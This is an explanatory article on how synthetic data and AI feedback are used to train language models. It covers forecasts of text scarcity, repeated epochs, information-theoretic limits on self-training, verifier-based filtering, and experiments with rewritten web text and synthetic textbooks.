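# Synthetic data and AI feedback in training language models, and how they compare with human data

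## What are synthetic data and AI feedback, and why do developers use them?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Synthetic data is training text that such a model has written, either from scratch or by rewriting an existing document. AI feedback is a model's judgement of an answer, such as a score or a preference between two answers, which developers use as a training signal in place of a person's judgement. Developers now use both routinely. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of language model training. For example, A.X K2's developers trained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic text from stronger open models and from their own models (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Mellum2's training corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens includes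 synthetic code reviews, explanations and question-and-answer pairs alongside code from public repositories (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Training stages and the human signal in them

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.8 words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token at each position in a large body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token more likely. One full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. To measure progress, developers hold some text back from training and calculate the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, so lower is better.

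Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The usual formula is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that E is the lowest possible loss, which remains because nobody can fully predict the next word. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and for a given amount of computation, the best result comes from about 20 tokens per parameter. The model and dataset should therefore grow together, with about ten times more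 text for a hundred times more computation.

A pretrained model continues text, which does not always produce a good answer to a question. In post-training, developers teach the model to behave as they want, which requires more specific work from people than writing for other readers.

| Human signal | What people supply | Model-made substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Books, web pages, articles, code | Documents that a model writes or rewrites |
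| Demonstrations | Good answers to sample requests, for the model to imitate | Answers from another model, or the model's own best answers |
| Judgements | Ratings of answers, or choices between two answers | Ratings and choices by a model |

Judgements usually affect the model indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When an AI model makes the comparisons instead of people, or scores the answers directly, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

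### How much human text there is

Even a large library can supply only a small part of a pretraining corpus. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 1,075,899 scanned volumes from Harvard Library in more than 250 languages. The collection contains about 250 billion tokens, one fortieth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Most of the remaining text has to come from the web.

The best-known estimate of the total is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages train models as well as curated text or better, which undermined that assumption, and Villalobos,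 Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the forecast.

The revised calculation starts from Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that 10 to 40% of this is worth training on after deduplication, then scale the figure up because a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion already includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so the distinct usable text is nearer 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

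Demand for training text is growing much faster than the supply. Training sets for notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of the web's text at no more than 10% a year. On those trends, they gave an 80% chance that training sets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date depends on how much developers overtrain. Many train a smaller model on far more text than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, because smaller models take less computing power to run. If everyone overtrained fivefold, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundredfold it would have run out in 2025.

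Epoch AI's newer work leaves the picture much the same. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives a stock of between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, raises the growth of datasets to 2.7-fold a year and concludes that frontier training runs could use all of the public text before 2030. The accompanying summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says there is enough to keep scaling until at least 2027 and calls the bottleneck surmountable, partly because reasoning models had by then made the case for synthetic data stronger. (Google DeepMind commissioned that work.)

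Training compute has not hit such a limit yet. It has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. In the 2024 forecast, the text runs out at about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times more. At fivefold growth a year, compute would reach that level in a little under three years, so this rough check also gives 2028.

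Developers who run out of new text can still make progress for a while by enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could make use of up to 100 times as much computation before the gains level off. Text in some languages, however, has long been scarce. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives about 100 million tokens as a realistic figure for what remains of a common web corpus in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering.

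### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of training text is to train for more epochs, or passes through the same text. Until 2023, developers trained most large models on their text only once, and it was unclear how much a second pass would help. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens once and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

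They summed up the results in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would do the same work:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs then count as about 3.7 epochs' worth of fresh text, and sixteen as about 10.5. The total never passes 16 epochs' worth, however long training goes on. This gives the rule of thumb that training for four epochs is almost as good as using the same amount of fresh text, and that going beyond sixteen adds little.

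The formula lets the benefit of repetition fall to zero but not below, a limitation its creators acknowledged. In fact, a model can start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that a formula fits better if it counts repeated tokens at full value and then adds a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs (R) and with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct text (N/U). In its simplest form it is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The choice of formula affects how developers should use their computation. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the 2023 formula was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, while under the new one it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues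 trained both, and the larger model predicted held-out text better (a perplexity of 17.73 against 19.34, where lower is better). They also cut the penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) shows that the best number of epochs depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Averaged over all the repeats, the value fell to half after four or five epochs at ordinary training lengths, and after about ten with 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion, but it barely changed when the corpus grew along with the model. Earlier studies held different things fixed, which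 explains much of their disagreement about whether large models tolerate repetition.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, the opposite of what Chai and Xiong report. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted formula, and Chai and Xiong found that this method turns small errors in the fit into large errors in the value of a token. Chai and Xiong took their own figures from measured loss curves, which seems safer. Qin and colleagues also extrapolate that four epochs is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but their largest model had 600 million parameters.

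Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is mixed with other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs that combined a small corpus, such as German or mathematical text, with a much larger supply of fresh general text. In these mixtures, the small corpus could usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times. This helps developers working with a language that has little text, such as Basque, but it helps less when general text has run out. The 2026 experiments all used models of roughly 2 billion parameters or fewer, so the right number of epochs for the largest models is still an extrapolation.

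### Why demonstrations and ratings are scarce too

People wrote most web text for their own reasons, and developers collected it afterwards, but demonstrations and ratings exist only if somebody commissions them. A large developer can easily afford to commission demonstrations, but nobody can afford to commission a pretraining corpus. Suppose a writer earns 20 dollars an hour and produces 500 finished words in that time. A trillion tokens, a tenth of a current pretraining corpus, is about 800 billion words, which would take 1.6 billion hours to write and cost 32 billion dollars. At the same wage, a hundred thousand demonstrations that take half an hour each would cost a million dollars.

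Post-training is therefore limited less by total cost than by the supply of skilled people. A demonstration is only as good as its writer, so a proof or a difficult piece of software needs a writer who could have produced it unaided. Raters need similar skill to read two long answers and notice which one contains the mistake. Ratings also become outdated, because they describe one model's answers and the model makes different mistakes after further training. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues observed that leading laboratories spent far less on data than on computation, but expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

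A model can produce text and judgements at any hour, in whatever quantity the developer's chips allow. Epoch AI notes that in early 2024 OpenAI's models were already generating on the order of 100 billion tokens a day, equivalent to the whole Harvard collection every two and a half days. Developers can also generate a large amount of training data from a small amount of human material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and used them to generate trillions of tokens of training data for its reasoning model R1.

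### Where the extra signal comes from

However much text or scoring is generated, it can improve a model only if it contains something the model hasn't already learned. That can come from a stronger teacher, a verifier, or further computation on the same sources. For example, if a physics textbook says that a dropped stone falls a distance of ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, a model could use the formula to generate worked problems that aren't in the book.

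A larger model, the teacher, could rewrite this page for the student, the model in training. Niklaus and colleagues tested instructions of this kind, asking a model to turn a web page into a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a mathematical word problem. Suppose the teacher writes a tutorial and adds that the formula fails once air resistance matters, which the textbook page did not mention and the student had not learned. The teacher learned this from other text in its own training. Researchers call this distillation, and it works only when a better teacher is available.

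The same page could become a set of exercises, such as calculating how long a stone takes to fall 45 metres if g is 10 m/s². The student model writes twenty solutions, a short program calculates the correct answer of 3 seconds, and the developer keeps the solutions that reach it. If only five of the twenty were right, the student now trains on data that is better than its usual output, without using a stronger model. The improvement comes from the verifier, which here is the short program but can also be an answer key, a set of software tests or another model. Any mistakes the verifier makes carry over into the training data.

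Or the student could rework the page unaided. It might restate the formula as questions and answers, or work out that a stone falling for twice as long falls four times as far. This adds no outside information, and nobody checks the result. But the student doesn't learn everything in a page from one pass, as the experiments with repeated epochs show, and it may learn more from a reworked version than from rereading the original. Without checks, the student can also train on its own errors, and models may degrade over many such rounds, an effect known as model collapse.

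Real training pipelines often combine these, which makes their results hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues treat paraphrases, like repeated epochs, as tokens computed from a fixed corpus. But the model that wrote their paraphrases had 1.7 billion parameters and had been trained on its own corpus, while the students had between 14 million and 600 million parameters. Paraphrases beat plain repetition for the smallest students. The new wording may have helped, or the students may have been learning from a stronger teacher. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment in which each student writes its own paraphrases.

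## How can a model's own output teach it anything new?

A student that trains on its own paraphrases receives nothing from outside, and a theorem of information theory seems to imply that it can't gain from them. The theorem, called the data processing inequality, concerns mutual information. The mutual information of X and Y, or I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. Then:

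I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing Y can lose information about X but can't add any. For example, let X be the result of a fair coin toss, which is one bit of information. A clerk writes down the result but makes a mistake one time in ten, so the note Y carries 0.53 bits about the toss. A second clerk copies the note with the same error rate. The copy Z disagrees with the toss 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits about it. Even a perfect copy of the note would carry only 0.53 bits.

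The proof is short. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X splits in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the extra information Z gives about X to someone who already has Y. It is zero in a Markov chain X → Y → Z. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

For a language model, X is the world, Y is the training corpus and Z is text from a model trained on that corpus. If the corpus doesn't record the depth of a particular lake, no paraphrase of the corpus can supply it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. Random sampling doesn't help either. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computers sample with pseudorandom number generators, so the model, the prompt and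 the generator's starting value completely determine the text.

Models still improve when trained on synthetic data. The theorem is correct, so either its assumptions don't hold here or it measures something other than model performance.

### Information from outside the chain

The inequality assumes that the corpus is the only link between the world and the generated text. In distillation, the teacher's training text is a second link. The inequality still holds, but the limit is now the combined information in both corpora.

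A verifier such as an answer key also has its own access to the truth, but it provides much less information, at most one bit for each draft it accepts or rejects. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study what those bits can achieve in a simple setting, linear regression. They fit a model to real observations, use it to generate new answers and add random noise to each one. A verifier accepts an answer if it lies within a fixed threshold distance of the truth, and reveals nothing else. They prove that a model retrained on the accepted answers can predict better than the original.

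The noise matters because it makes some answers better than the model's usual ones. Suppose the model predicts 10 where the truth is 12, and the verifier accepts answers within 1 of the truth. Without noise, the verifier rejects the answer and the model learns nothing from this case. With enough noise, some answers fall between 11 and 13, and training on them raises the prediction. If the noise is small compared with the model's errors, most accepted answers come from cases where the model was already accurate, so the improvement is limited.

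Halving the verifier's threshold cuts the original error's contribution to the new model's expected squared error to about a sixteenth, if the noise is large, enough answers pass, and the developer retrains all the parameters. But a lower threshold makes the verifier stricter, which leaves fewer answers to train on. When Sheen and Zhou retrained only some of the parameters, lowering the threshold first reduced the error and then increased it.

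### What computation can add

The data processing inequality also does not account for how much computation it takes to extract information. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so in information theory the primes add no information for anyone who has the product. In practice, finding them may take more computing power than anyone has. A student model given the primes would learn something it could not have worked out itself.

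Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for learners with limited computation. It starts from compression. One way to send a dataset is to send a program that predicts the data, followed by the details that the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the best program P\* is the one that minimises the total length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

X now stands for the dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed for the remaining details. The best program, P\*, is the one that gives the smallest total. Its length, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The second term for P\* is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is the information that still looks random to a learner with that much computation. A string such as 01010101 has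 little of either, while a long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Computation can increase both the apparent randomness and the structure in data. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. In ordinary information theory, the string contains no more information than the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. The generator adds only apparent randomness, which is useless as training data, but other computations create structure.

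Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve. It records the loss on each new piece of data before the model trains on it, subtracts the final loss and adds up the differences:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss)

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate would be one million bits. The estimate is large when the model keeps improving for a long time. Random data gives an area of about zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data gives a small area because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. A more rigorous method, which tracks how far a student's predictions differ from a teacher's throughout training, takes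 2 to 10 times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

One of the experiments used cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues gave language models a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 steps. They measured the information in 100 million tokens of these final rows for three rules:

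| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic and easy to reverse | Falls quickly, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data were almost identical and used the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn. A model without the computation to simulate every step had to learn how larger patterns move and collide. In a further experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out the intermediate rows. With enough computation, these models suddenly began to compress the data better than the others, probably because they had learned the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The amount of structure in a dataset therefore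 depends on the learner as well as the data.

Finzi and colleagues explain the game-playing program AlphaZero in the same way. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. A short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation, but that would take an infeasible amount of computation. The network contains strategic patterns that let it play well without searching exhaustively. AlphaZero also had a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who won each game, so it isn't a pure case of learning from computation.

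Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures how much structure the data contains, regardless of what that structure is. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict and has higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

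Epiplexity also does not measure truth. An intricate and consistent fictional history could have as much epiplexity as a real one. This matters when epiplexity is used as a target. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a method that trains a generator to write high-epiplexity data for a separate learner. The generator's reward depends on how much each new batch lowers the learner's loss on the generated text collected so far. On its own, this reward does not measure whether any of the text is true.

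### Selecting among a model's own drafts

A model can also act as its own verifier. This is useful if it judges answers better than it writes them, much as most people find it easier to check a completed Sudoku than to solve one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as:

gap(f, g) = J(f after selection by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain from its own judgement. The gap is positive if, on every question, the verifier tends to give more weight to better answers. A model trained on the selected answers gains at least the gap minus any error in imitating them.

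For example, suppose 30% of a model's drafts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 30% to 27 out of 41, or about 66%, a gap of 36 percentage points. In general, if a share p of the drafts is right, and the verifier accepts right drafts at rate a and wrong drafts at rate b, the share of right answers among those kept is:

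pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Only the ratio of a to b affects this share, as the table shows for a model that is right 30% of the time.

| Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Kept out of 1,000 | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 410 | 66% |
| 45% | 10% | 205 | 66% |
| 90% | 5% | 305 | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 30% |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong drafts equally often, so filtering shrinks the set without raising the share of right drafts. Its decision carries zero bits of information about whether a draft is right, compared with about 0.33 bits in the first row.

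A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second verifier has the same acceptance rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Of the 27 right and 14 wrong drafts, it would keep about 24 right and 3 wrong, so about 90% of the final set would be right. But if the 14 wrong drafts all reflect a misconception that the generator and both verifiers share, all 14 would pass again. At most about 66% of the final set would then be right. More checks of the same kind wouldn't remove the misconception, and training on this set would reinforce it.

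The average also doesn't show which questions the right drafts answer. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts for an easy question, of which 50 are right, and 100 for a hard question, of which 10 are right. The overall share is still 30%, and 66% of the drafts the first verifier keeps are again right. But 45 of the 54 right drafts it keeps answer the easy question, and two thirds of the drafts it keeps for the hard question are wrong. Sheen and Zhou found a similar bias in regression, where selection can favour cases that the model already handles well. A developer can reduce this bias by keeping the same number of drafts for each question, though most of those kept for the hard question would still be wrong.

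The measured gaps vary widely. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from pretrained models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the checking methods. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, three checking methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and accepting only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A model needs some ability to reason before it can check even a Sudoku, although the check is easy in theory.

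### Sharpening

If no information comes from outside, a model that improves through its own judgement must already contain what it needs. Huang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge is hard to reach because of how models generate text. A model writes one token at a time, but it can also calculate the probability of a complete answer. Suppose it starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", it chooses equally between two endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After "B", it chooses the same ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, produces an answer starting with "A", although the most likely complete answer starts with "B".

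A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is computationally intractable in the worst case. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards answers that it scores higher itself. The score could be the probability of the complete answer or the model's own rating of it. The developer can sample many answers, keep the highest-scoring one and train the model to produce it on the first attempt. The model then doesn't have to repeat the search each time, although the training adds no information about the world.

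Sharpening can only work with answers the model sometimes produces. If the best answer has a probability of one in a thousand, finding it takes about a thousand samples on average. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method that can only sample answers and calculate their probabilities, the worst-case number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/probability for the best answer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit in theory, but only for models with additional mathematical structure.

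The researchers also tested the method by sampling 50 answers per question and training on the most probable one. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised the accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% in relative terms on a set of difficult mathematics problems, by 12% on logic questions and by only 2% on school arithmetic. These figures probably overstate the gains, because the researchers chose combinations of models and tasks that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

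High probability is an imperfect sign of quality. Each additional token lowers an answer's probability, which favours short answers that skip the reasoning. When, without further training, Huang and colleagues selected GPT-3.5's most probable answers to school arithmetic questions, taking more samples could make the results worse. Choosing the most common final answer generally worked better. But if the model's most common answer is a misconception, either rule would select it.

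### Recognising facts before producing them

Reasoning can make an answer easier to check, but it's less obvious why a model should recognise a fact that it can't recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested this with 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. It trained eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only on statements, using ten for each fact. It then asked the models either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one.

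In all four families, the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. Further training usually closed the gap, although it remained in one of the smaller models. The order makes sense, because verifying a fact requires only a yes or no, while producing it requires the whole name. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

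Models may still be unreliable at correcting their own facts. Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A verifier that did this would let outdated answers into a training set.

The results of Davidson and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on factual questions, but the two teams measured different things. In Song's study, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and selecting among its own answers changed this by less than one point. Davidson's team asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. By the formula above,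 filtering its answers at these rates would produce a set that was 87% right. But the wrong scores in the test were altered versions of the real ones, not mistakes that GPT 5.4 had made. A model is likely to find its own mistakes more plausible, and those are the ones it has to reject in self-training.

### What the theories leave unexplained

Developers can't yet use any of these theories to predict how much a model will gain from training on its own output. The generation-verification gap has to be measured, which requires the correct answers. Song and colleagues found that, with some methods of checking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. But the rate of growth differed between model families, and only after seeing the results did they explain why just the largest models improved at Sudoku. Sharpening depends on how often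 a model produces good answers and whether it scores them higher than bad ones, and both vary by task. Sheen and Zhou's formulas do predict the size of the gain, but only for linear regression with a verifier that measures every error exactly.

It is also unclear why the gains stop so soon. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models may have settled on wrong answers to some questions and lost the rare correct ones, but did not establish this as the cause. Part of the improvement in the first round came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the format the test required.

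The theories offer even less guidance for text with no right answer to check, such as a rewritten web page. Epiplexity can rank datasets once models have trained on them, but it can't predict how much a given rewrite will improve a particular skill. Developers have to find that out by training models on rewritten and original text and comparing the results.

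## How much does rewriting web text improve pretraining?

Training on a mix of original and rewritten web text usually gives a better model than training on the original text alone. The size of the gain depends on the natural text used for comparison, the format of the rewrites and the test. In most of the experiments, the rewriter had been trained on far more text than the student model, so some of the gain may be distillation.

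In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). They had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite passages from C4, a noisy web corpus, in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, usually on equal parts of original and rewritten text.

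A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and rewrites of that text averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. A model trained on the same 85 billion tokens without the rewrites averaged 47.4%, and one trained on 170 billion tokens of C4 did no better, at 47.3%. Maini and colleagues estimated that WRAP, their rewriting method, made pretraining about three times faster.

### From web page to training text

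At the chip maker NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, applied rewriting to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their pipeline shows what happens to a page about dental care, for example:

1. Software extracts the text from the page and discards it if it is not in English or duplicates another page. Three classifiers, which are small models trained to grade text, score its quality. The page keeps its highest score and goes into one of five quality tiers.
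2. The pipeline cuts the page into passages. The longest allowed passage is between 512 and 2,000 tokens, including the prompt, because the rewriter tended to oversimplify longer ones.
3. The prompt depends on the tier. For the lowest tier, it asks for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. For the highest tier, the pipeline uses that prompt and four others, which ask for questions with answers, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts.
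4. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, writes the new text. One of its questions was whether flossing matters for someone who brushes twice a day. The answer was yes, because floss reaches areas that a brush cannot.
5. The pipeline deletes unfinished outputs and those under 50 tokens, and removes stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". It attaches the questions and answers to the end of the original passage.
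6. Developers mix the rewrites with natural text and train on both.

Using the five prompts, a model turned 451 billion tokens of the best text into about 1.5 trillion. In total, a model wrote 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens. The pipeline checks the form of each output but not its truth, and Su and colleagues did not verify that the rewrites were accurate or faithful to their sources. The data therefore contains almost no signal from a verifier, unlike solutions checked against an answer key.

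In its main comparison, NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. The model trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tests, against 57.0 for the one trained on DCLM, a leading corpus of filtered web text. But Nemotron-CC also used a different filter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

Four further models came closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. In the first pair, replacing low-quality documents with their rewrites raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0. However, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and Su and colleagues suspected that rewriting had introduced some misinformation. In the second pair, one model was trained on the high-quality text eight times, while the other was trained on it four times and on rewrites in place of the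 remaining repeats. The rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Rewriting therefore added about 1 to 1.5 points on average, and the gain in the second pair was measured against heavily repeated text.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that Nemotron-CC works well partly because it states the same knowledge in several ways. In earlier experiments from the same project, when the training text worded facts in varied ways, models learned them in a form they could later retrieve.

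The benefit can be much smaller late in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes three short runs that each trained the same pretrained model on another 10 billion tokens. One used natural text from Nemotron-CC, another used question-and-answer rewrites of the same documents, and the third used both. Their average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. The developers chose the natural text because it did slightly better on knowledge and arithmetic.

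### Textbooks written from scratch

The best-known early work on synthetic pretraining data is Microsoft's Phi series, which began in 2023. Microsoft had larger models such as GPT-3.5 write new textbook-style lessons and exercises instead of rewriting existing documents. Small Phi models matched much larger ones on certain tasks, but Microsoft disclosed little about how it made the data. Maini and colleagues pointed out that the improvement could have come from the quality of the writing or from choosing topics that suited the tests.

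In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, an open dataset made in a similar way. It contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Web extracts were used to suggest topics, but Mixtral had to supply the content. This is distillation, so the data has the same gaps and mistakes as Mixtral. A smaller and cheaper model can rewrite web text because the source text already contains the facts.

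Summarising existing web pages may work as well as having a larger model write from memory, as was done for Cosmopedia. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) compares Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages written by a model with 8 billion parameters. Each student trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion synthetic tokens. Both kinds of synthetic text gave average scores of about 47%, against 45.5% for training on the web text twice. The summariser was a much stronger model than the student, so this result does not rule out distillation as a source of the gain.

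Training on textbooks alone works poorly. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained on Cosmopedia scored 10.33, compared with 13.77 for one trained on DCLM. But Cosmopedia can help when mixed with natural text. DatologyAI combined 40% Cosmopedia with 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. At 8 billion parameters, a model trained on the mixture scored 58.6%, compared with 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama alone.

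### Rewrites alone and in mixtures

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these approaches under the same conditions by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. The synthetic text, generated by Mistral-7B, consisted of polished rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, and textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. The researchers measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

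Models learned no faster from rewrites alone than from web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss as pure web text 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds textbooks remained behind.

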